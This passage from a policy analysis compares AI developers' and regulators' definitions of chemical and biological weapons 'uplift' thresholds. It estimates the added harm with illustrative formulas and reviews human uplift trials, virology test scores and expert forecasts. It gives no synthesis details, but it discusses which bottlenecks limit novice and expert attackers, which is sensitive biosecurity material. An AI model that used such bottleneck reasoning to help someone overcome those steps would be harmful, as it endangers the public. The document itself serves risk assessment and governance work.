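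Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on, though he thanks the company for announcing this in advance. He thinks the rewrite makes future trust and coordination harder, both between AI companies and with governments. His complaint is about the whole policy, not the definition of novel weapons, but it applies to any threshold whose author can change both the definition and the consequences of crossing it.

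### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The definitions below come from documents that the three companies published in 2025, and any of them may have changed its wording since.

Google DeepMind began with a division much like OpenAI's. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had one level for a model that significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and another for a model that significantly enables an expert to develop novel ones. By February 2025, the company had replaced both with a single level for CBRN uplift. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches this level if the uplift it gives to actors with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company measures this uplift in what it calls reference scenarios.

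Google DeepMind's definition refers to "expected harm", which makes it closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, although Google DeepMind gives no number for that harm. The definition classifies people by their resources rather than their training, so a poorly funded expert and a poorly funded novice both count as low-resourced, even though they need very different help. It covers both known and new weapons, so it has no separate step for new ones.

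Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 uses OpenAI's words for a different distinction. Meta first describes catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. It then rates a model by how much it contributes to one of these scenarios:

- **High** means that the model gives significant uplift towards carrying out a scenario but does not make it possible to carry out the whole scenario.
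- **Critical** means that the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario, and that Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the way it plans to release the model.

Meta's list of outcomes separates the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill from the development of novel, high-impact biological weapons by highly skilled people. Either outcome could lead Meta to rate a model High or Critical.

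Suppose a model gives a novice everything needed to make a known chemical weapon, no other tool could do the same, and Meta has no adequate safeguard. Meta would rate this model Critical, while OpenAI would rate it High. Now suppose a model gives an expert a great deal of help towards a highly dangerous new agent but leaves one essential problem unsolved. Meta would rate this model High. OpenAI would probably not rate it Critical, because it does not enable the expert to develop the agent, and would rate it High only if it could also help novices with known threats. A shared High rating from two companies is therefore weak evidence that their models have similar abilities.

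Safeguards also affect Meta's rating, as they affected OpenAI's scores before April 2025. A Meta model might have the relevant ability but avoid the Critical rating because Meta can contain the risk.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, took another approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. Its criterion for release is that a model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help that the model should refuse. This measures how a model behaves once its safeguards are in place. A model with expert knowledge of biological weapons would pass if it nearly always refused to share that knowledge, but OpenAI would still rate it High. The criterion also gives every restricted query the same weight, so an answer that helps a novice with one small step counts as much as an answer that solves an expert's hardest problem.

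### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess several risks, including CBRN attacks and accidents. This covers models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact those actors could have, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

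In the EU Code, lower barriers correspond roughly to OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1, and greater impact corresponds roughly to Critical and CB-2. But the Code joins the two with "or" without ranking them. Greater impact also doesn't require a new weapon. The Code's description covers an expert who uses a model to make a known weapon far more destructive, but OpenAI's current definitions have no clause for experts working on known threats.

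Under the Code, developers define their own risk tiers, at least partly in terms of what their models can do. This is presumably why OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has numbered tiers.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, has a single definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of model behaviour, one of which is providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

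In SB 53, "expert-level" describes the quality of the help, not the skill of the person receiving it. If the possible harm is large enough, the definition covers both a model that guides a novice through a known process as an expert would and a model that works with a specialist on something new. OpenAI and Anthropic treat these two cases separately. SB 53 also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which neither company's definition of its lower threshold now mentions.

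The law's own baseline excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large, general-purpose model the law regulates. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as evidence that information is already available, but not a competitor's chatbot. Unlike OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this one changes as people publish more, but the spread of other AI models does not by itself change it.

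SB 53's CBRN clause refers to assistance, which suggests that a person is still involved. The law mentions conduct without meaningful human oversight in a separate clause about cyberattacks and serious crimes such as murder.

### The definitions compared

The table gives the wording of each threshold. "None stated" means the threshold itself has no such condition, even if the developer uses one in its tests or elsewhere in its policy.

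| Threshold | Actor | Novelty | Severity floor | Baseline | Automation named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Novice | Known | None stated | Tools of 2021 | No |
| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | Expert; not stated for the full cycle | Novel; regulated or novel for the full cycle | Highly dangerous, such as a new Category A agent; none stated for the full cycle | None stated | Yes, for biological threats |
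| Anthropic CB-1, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Non-novel, in the heading only | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated | No |
| Anthropic CB-2, July 2026 | Well-resourced team | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 | No |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Either | "Severe scale", without a figure | None stated | No |
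| Meta High and Critical, February 2025 | Depends on the outcome, from low to high skill | Either, as separate outcomes | Catastrophic outcome, without a figure | For Critical, what is possible without the model | No |
| xAI release criterion, August 2025 | Any user | Either | None stated | None stated | No |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Malicious actors | Either | None stated | None stated | No |
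| California SB 53, 2025 | Anyone | Either | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Public information from sources other than foundation models | Not for CBRN weapons |

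## Why some capabilities are ranked as more severe than others

OpenAI and Anthropic both rank help for experts who want to make new weapons above help for novices who want to make known ones. Which is more dangerous depends on how many people each kind of help would reach, how often they would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful attack would do.

### A formula for added harm

For one kind of actor, the harm that an AI model adds in a year is roughly:

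added expected harm = *N* × *t* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

*N* is the number of people with enough training and resources to use the model's help, and *t* is the chance that one of them tries to make and use a weapon in a given year. *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the uplift in the chance of success, and *H* is the harm from one success. The total is the sum over every kind of actor.

The numbers in the table are invented. In every row, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year.

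| Group and weapon | People | Chance of success, without and with the model | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, known weapon | 100,000 | 1% and 10% | 1,000 | 9 |
| Experts, novel weapon | 1,000 | 0.1% and 1% | 10 million | 90 |
| More novices, known weapon | 10 million | 1% and 10% | 1,000 | 900 |

In the first row, 100,000 people together make 0.1 attempts a year. Multiplying this by an uplift of 0.09 and by 1,000 deaths gives 9 expected deaths a year.

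The first two rows match the companies' ranking. The experts add ten times as much expected harm as the novices, although there are only a hundredth as many and they still fail 99 times out of 100. The two groups would add equal expected harm if the model helped one million novices instead of 100,000, and at ten million the order reverses.

These averages don't show how rare the attacks are. The model adds about one successful attack every 110 years in the first row and about one every 110,000 years in the second. Governments might eventually learn from experience that they had misjudged the first risk, but nobody can check the second estimate that way.

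### More attacks, worse attacks and automated attempts

OpenAI's High threshold is mostly about the number of successful attacks. It covers known weapons, so the harm from each successful attack stays about the same, but more people can carry one out.

The expert clause of the Critical threshold mostly concerns *H*. Doctors who recognise a known disease can raise the alarm with the first patients, and may already have vaccines, treatments and tests. Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that every unknown property of a new agent delays an effective response. He treats novelty as a matter of degree. A variant that escapes a vaccine calls for a new one, but much of what doctors know about the original disease may still apply.

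The full-cycle clause is mostly about the number of attempts. An attacker who has to do skilled work by hand may have time for only one. If a model does the work with automated equipment, the same attacker might manage ten. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, like the novices' attempts in the table, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The novices in the first row would add about 64 expected deaths a year instead of 9, even if each used only one weapon. The increase would be smaller if the attempts kept failing for the same reason.

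### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied a formula of this kind to the danger of an individual or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. He estimated the formula's terms from historical cases, expert interviews, forecasts and comparisons with other rare events, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents.

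His first AI scenario assumes that AI greatly helps people with science degrees do the laboratory work and plan an attack. The second adds help with discovering viruses that could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Neither includes safeguards. Six subject-matter experts also gave estimates.

| | Baseline | Help with laboratory work and planning | The same, plus virus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
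| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, median of the six experts | 5,000 | 7,000 | 68,000 |

In the first scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. In the baseline, Righetti assumes that someone with a PhD in laboratory biology is ten times as likely to try as someone with a bachelor's degree in science, partly because the biologist is more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. If the experts in the invented example were also ten times as likely to try as the novices, they would add 900 expected deaths a year, the same number as the ten million novices.

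An AI model can also change the rate of trying. Righetti doubles this rate for people with bachelor's degrees because better odds of success may tempt more of them to try. In his calculations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only their laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of trying rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Uplift tests measure only the success rate, so they could miss much of the added risk.

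The table does not isolate the effect of novelty, because it adds virus discovery on top of wide access to laboratory help. But Righetti's formula multiplies its terms, so the effect of novelty can be roughly estimated. Adding virus discovery multiplies his estimate of expected deaths by 3.7. Applied to the baseline, the same factor would add about 5,400 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 from laboratory and planning help alone. On his numbers, wide access matters more than novelty.

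The six experts' median estimates support the opposite ranking. In their estimates, virus discovery would multiply expected deaths by nearly ten, adding about 44,000 to the baseline, while laboratory and planning help would add only 2,000. Neither result settles the ranking, because the experts had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, and their median range for the baseline is 58 to 237,000 deaths a year.

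Righetti's estimates undermine the invented example's assumption that a known weapon kills about 1,000 people. He estimates that a known virus, once released, has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. If he is roughly right, a successful attack with some known threats would cause harm much closer to the Critical level than OpenAI's two definitions suggest.

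### Strong actors, weak actors and the length of the chain

Righetti left out states and larger organisations. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) compare the biological risk from the many actors with few resources with the risk from the few actors with many. They treat an attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. An actor's chance of success at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest. They also assume that power is distributed according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

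Under these assumptions, an attack most likely comes from a strong actor. Suppose one strong actor has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and 1,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance (again, invented numbers). If everyone tries once and the chain has six steps, the strong actor has a 53% chance of completing it, while the weak actors together can expect only 0.06 successes. With three steps, the strong actor's chance is 73% and the weak actors can expect eight successes. Removing three steps therefore raises the strong actor's chance by a little over a third but multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by 125.

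*Who Should We Fear More* also concludes, in general form, that as the chain of steps to an attack gets shorter, weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source. An AI model that does some of the steps for its user shortens the chain, and one that completes the full cycle removes most of it, which is a reason to rank full automation as more severe even when the weapon is not new. The result only covers who is likely to be behind an attack, so estimates of the harm per attack have to come from other sources.

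*Who Should We Fear More* finds that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. Montague bases his case on this point, arguing that the hardest step by far for a new agent is finding out whether it would spread in the real world. That depends mostly on the environment and cannot be calculated from the agent's design, so even a very intelligent AI would lack the necessary data. He concludes that only a well-resourced programme that intends harm could produce a biological weapon with global consequences.

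Montague's argument is theoretical, and he says that empirical data are lacking. If he is right, his argument supports treating novel weapons as the worst outcome. But it also implies that an AI model would give most experts little uplift towards one, because the model could not help with the step that stops them. In the formula, *H* would be enormous and *p*₁ − *p*₀ would be close to zero.

### What forecasters expect

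The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports what was then the largest survey of expert views on the subject. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

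In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey in which the same institute asked 77 forecasters about an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The survey was tied to a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks.

| Survey | Assumption | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
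| 2025, experts | None | 0.3% |
| 2025, experts | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| 2025, experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular living virus | 1.25% |
| 2025, experts | The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |
| Later, all forecasters | 5% of novices with AI succeed at the trial's main tasks | 0.3% |
| Later, all forecasters | 25% succeed | 0.7% |
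| Later, all forecasters | 50% succeed | 1.3% |

The 2025 survey does not test the ranking directly, since a novice with a known virus and an expert with a new one could both cause such an epidemic. Still, the surveyed experts estimated a slightly higher risk if an AI model got a good test score than if half of all non-experts could make a virus, although the second sounds like a much larger change in the world. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have thought that a model with that score would help skilled people too. In that case, a good part of the added risk they estimated comes from help that the High clause does not cover.

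In the later survey, risk rises more slowly than novices' success. A fivefold increase in success slightly more than doubles the risk, and a tenfold increase roughly quadruples it. This would fit if novices account for about 0.1 percentage points of the present 0.3% risk and only that part grows. Multiplying it by five and adding the remaining 0.2 gives 0.7%, and multiplying it by ten gives 1.2%. The forecasters did not break down their answers this way, and the remaining 0.2 would include laboratory accidents, which the survey also counted.

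After the forecasters learned that AI models from mid-2025 had not measurably helped novices in the trial, the median risk estimate among the 65 who answered both times fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Individual estimates varied widely around all these medians. Before the result, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

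### What expected value leaves out

The formula treats 10,000 attacks that kill 1,000 people each as equal to one attack that kills ten million. But during a series of smaller attacks, governments can tighten controls on materials, and a developer can restrict the model that helped. Righetti expects some defensive response after the first few attacks with agents that do not cause epidemics. A contagious agent that is already spreading cannot be recalled, and an attack severe enough to destroy governments and hospitals would also destroy the means of recovering from it. These are reasons to rank a single large attack above many smaller ones with the same expected deaths.

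Expected harm is also hard to estimate when a few extreme events account for most of it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses an earlier finding that a biological or chemical attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. If so, each tenfold increase in deaths adds roughly three times as much expected harm as the one before it. The average then depends on the worst attacks, which have never happened, and on where one assumes the pattern stops. The paper calls extending the pattern this way "naive".

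Righetti had the same difficulty when he used natural epidemics to estimate the toll of a deliberate one. Most of the averages he considered were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. His headline figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of many simulations. Strictly, the "expected" toll is the mean, which would be higher because a small share of the simulations produce very large tolls.

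Some capabilities matter mainly as warnings. A weak novel threat does little harm per success, so it scores low under the formula. In 2023, OpenAI still rated help with such threats High, as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. If a developer sees that a model can help an expert create a mild new agent, that model or its successor may soon help with a severe one, and the developer has time to prepare.

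This warning is more useful when the gap between the two abilities is larger. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his commentary on the 2023 version, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that one ability is an early sign of the other but thought the gap was small. He guessed that a model able to produce a weak novel threat during testing could produce a highly dangerous one for a determined expert, in which case the warning would come too late.

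Montague's argument implies the opposite problem, that the warning would mostly be a false alarm. If learning how a new agent would spread is vastly harder than making it, a model could help with weak novel threats for years without getting any closer to helping with a catastrophic one. The indicator is useful only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. OpenAI published no evidence on the size of this gap when it introduced the clause or when it deleted it.

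### Does wide access deserve the higher rank?

The third row of the invented example and Righetti's estimates suggest that helping very large numbers of people could be worse than helping a few experts. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity. It attributes most of the risk to non-state actors, because many people and groups would want to cause such a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. It argues that past bioterrorism has been rare and small mainly because the technology was too difficult. The author says the breakdown relies on "vibes and heuristics" and warns readers not to take its numbers too literally. OpenAI's deleted clause about untrained people had also put very wide access at Critical.

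A defender of the current ranking could point out that the forum post is about weapons far worse than most known ones. Somebody has to create them first, and Critical covers help with that. Once such a weapon exists, it becomes a known threat, and a model at High could help novices copy it. A new weapon therefore raises *H* for novices as well as experts, which the separate rows of the invented example do not capture.

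A stronger argument for ranking Critical above High is that safeguards work better against novices than against experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts thought that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase caused by AI. If they are right, it makes sense to let a developer release a High model with strong safeguards and to treat Critical more strictly. The ranking would then reflect the harm that remains after safeguards are in place.

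However, a developer does not control all the safeguards in that scenario. They include a requirement that the most advanced models stay proprietary, so that nobody can download and modify them, and laws in major economies that make suppliers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. A company that makes its own model harder to misuse still cannot pass those laws or stop a competitor from publishing a similar model. Without these measures, the case for keeping wide access below Critical is considerably weaker.

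### Is Critical set too high?

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's Critical thresholds were generally too high, because a mistake at that level could be irreversible. A developer that stops only when a model becomes Critical already has a Critical model, so he wanted OpenAI to stop earlier, when further development might take a model past the threshold. His strongest examples were cybersecurity and autonomy. He did not find the CBRN thresholds obviously too high or too low, but he considered them "a bit of a mess", because the High and Critical versions of two clauses described nearly the same ability. The exception was the full-cycle clause, which he called clearly useful and "quite scary".

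A threshold serves a different purpose from a safety margin. The Critical threshold identifies an ability dangerous enough to justify the strictest response. Lowering it would apply that response to models that may be used mainly for legitimate research, and people would still disagree about how close to the new threshold a developer could safely go. OpenAI's 2025 framework instead provides a margin by requiring additional safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical.

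That margin is only as reliable as the forecasts, and forecasters have recently underestimated how well AI would do on a written biology test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In the later survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the trial's main tasks, but Parry and colleagues report that only about 5% did.

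These misses are a reason to start applying the Critical safeguards well before forecasters expect them to be necessary, though they do not show that the Critical threshold should be lower. They also strengthen the case for an intermediate level that a developer can test for directly, which OpenAI's deleted clause about weak novel threats was meant to provide.

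## Helping people with basic training make known weapons

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds both concern a person with some scientific training who wants to make a kind of weapon that others have made. Such a person can already find a lot of written information, but usually lacks a teacher who can explain a method, work out why an attempt failed and suggest what to change. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, says that lack of access to expertise is a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. He worries that almost anyone can now get this expertise from a non-judgmental AI model.

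Early sceptics replied that a model only repeats what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting, also of SecureBio, disagrees in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He sees a stark difference between getting a complete answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

### What a model can and cannot replace

A model can take over much of the reading and planning. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera accepts that a model can retrieve obscure details and connect ideas from different disciplines faster than any literature search. But she points out that most of the remaining obstacles are physical. Somebody has to obtain the materials, equip a laboratory even though suppliers may refuse to sell to them, and do the work by hand.

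Like Sandberg and Nelson, Olvera treats the work as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each of seven steps had a 50% chance of success, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time. She concludes that an unskilled person's odds stay extremely low even if a model helps with some steps.

Uplift, though, depends on how much a model changes these odds. Suppose a model raised the chance of success from 50% to 70% at three of the seven steps. The whole chain would then succeed about 2% of the time, nearly three times as often as without the model. If the model helped equally at all seven steps, the chain would succeed about 8% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. So a model could make a novice several times more likely to succeed, even if the novice would still very likely fail. The increase depends heavily on how many steps the model can help with, and therefore on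 how much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge.

### Is tacit knowledge the real barrier?

The argument that specialised knowledge is a barrier comes largely from the history of weapons programmes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied why such programmes struggled. She argues that even states with ample money found biological weapons slow and expensive to develop, and rarely got the results they expected. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and handling, so a procedure that works for one team may fail for another that follows the same instructions. In her view, the greatest barrier was access to people with the right specialised knowledge, and poor management could waste that knowledge.

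Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the usual example of a group outside government that tried to make chemical and biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had money, premises and members with scientific training. It tried to make and use biological weapons, but its attempts caused no known deaths. It did make the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

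The cult's biological failures show that money and a science degree are not enough, which supports people who stress tacit knowledge. But the cult's members also had few outsiders they could safely ask for advice, and a model might now provide that advice. Almost all the trials described below are about biology, and the sarin attack is a reason to be careful about applying their conclusions to chemical weapons, which the High threshold also covers.

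Part of the disagreement arises because "tacit knowledge" covers both physical skill and judgement. Olvera's second essay, *Tacit Knowledge*, emphasises muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire by working beside a mentor. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes knowing why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix it, as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. A chatbot can't train someone's hands, but it can discuss a failed experiment if the user describes it or uploads a photograph.

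The barrier may also be lower now than in the period that historians study. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Video, for example, shows movements that are hard to describe in words. If they are right, AI models continue an earlier process, and some of what a novice can now learn is available without them.

### Written tests of virology

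The best-known test of practical judgement is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with other researchers. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and identifies the most likely problem. The designers looked for questions that people could not answer by searching the web. They also left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures related knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

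| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% |
| Novices with the internet and AI models | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, April 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 alone, April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Latest models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% |

The virologists' score looks worse than it is because the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. A person has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so random guessing would succeed one time in 16 on the shortest lists and one in 1,024 on the longest. The novices without AI therefore did little better than chance, while the virologists did much better.

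According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times reported that the newest models match teams of top virologists. However, scores in different reports may be based on different questions. For example, the developer Reflection tested its model Beam only on questions without images, which excluded 172 of the 279 questions in the full set (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

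The novices in the table come from the trial by Zhang and colleagues. With AI, they beat the virologists' average, although the comparison is not entirely fair because the virologists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the novices scored well below what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models they could consult, had scored alone.

### Trials of planning and computer work

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early human trial of GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher on average than those without it, and experts scored 0.88 points higher, but neither difference was statistically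 significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another null result from 2024, in which 15 small teams planned an attack with or without a model (*p* = 0.64).

By contrast, people with access to Claude in Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 wrote higher-scoring plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans against a detailed scoring guide. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 1.70 times as high.

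These ratios compare the quality of written plans. They don't imply that someone with Opus 4 would be 2.53 times as likely to make a weapon, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still fail because one step is wrong. The groups were also small, so a few unusually good or bad plans could have changed the ratio considerably.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial of work that can be done at a computer. Their 57 novices attempted tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Access to several AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

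The models made no significant difference on one set of tasks, a virology design problem on which the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suggest that participants therefore had to interpret the right source rather than find it. If so, much of the models' usual advantage came from finding information. This conclusion is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

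Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because the participants were answering test questions, several sets of which avoid the most hazardous subjects. Someone who asked for openly dangerous help might have been refused much more often.

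### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Working with the non-profit Active Site, they observed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

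The participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve, and each person had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

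| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who kept to the full programme | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| All core tasks, estimated by pooling the data | – | – | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task, estimated by pooling the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

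The main result, in the first row, rests on nine successes, four with AI and five without. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The interval includes both a large reduction in success and a rise from 6.6% to about 17%.

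Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial because there were too few successes for the planned one, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

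The same model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence. If the three tasks were independent and AI improved each by a factor of 1.4, the gain over the sequence would be nearly threefold. The estimate is probably smaller because the tasks differ and because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. The seven-step example above assumed independence, so it likely overstates how fast small improvements compound.

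The AI group was also ahead of the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend that did not reach statistical significance. Some of the participants who had got further might have finished with more time, but the trial did not follow them beyond eight weeks.

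The participants only partly match the people in OpenAI's definition of High. About half were from biological fields, a third studied other sciences or technical subjects, and the rest came from the humanities or elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in the cell-growing task, and too few people succeeded at the harder tasks to test for one there.

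Smaller laboratory studies are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an Anthropic study of eight people that found no evidence of uplift, and a ten-person pilot in which the AI group did better but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

### What held the novices back

The trial gives mixed evidence on whether hands-on skill is the main barrier. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than text can. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, the task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which starts with a problem they could have solved entirely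 on a computer.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what went wrong. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before starting the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the correct pieces. Since only 12 completed the task, most of the failures seemed to have happened during the practical work.

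But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 participants had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. The models had often given incorrect advice, so much of what looked like clumsiness was the result of bad information.

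The 41% is an upper estimate of how well novices might do with good advice, because the participants who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and so might have been better at the practical work too. The figure also doesn't measure uplift, because it covers only the AI group. But it does weaken the argument that novices cannot do the work and so better models would make little difference. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

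The novices' use of the models was another limit. Despite four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Using a model more did not predict success at growing cells, and people's belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice may need days of failed work to discover an error that an expert might notice at once.

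### Why tests and trials disagree, and what each can rule out

In a written test, an expert has already decided which facts matter, used the correct terms and, in the Virology Capabilities Test, listed the possible answers. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. Hong and colleagues think this difference explains part of the gap between strong test scores and weak laboratory results. The trial on computer tasks supports this explanation, since novices there also did worse than the models alone, even though nobody had to handle equipment.

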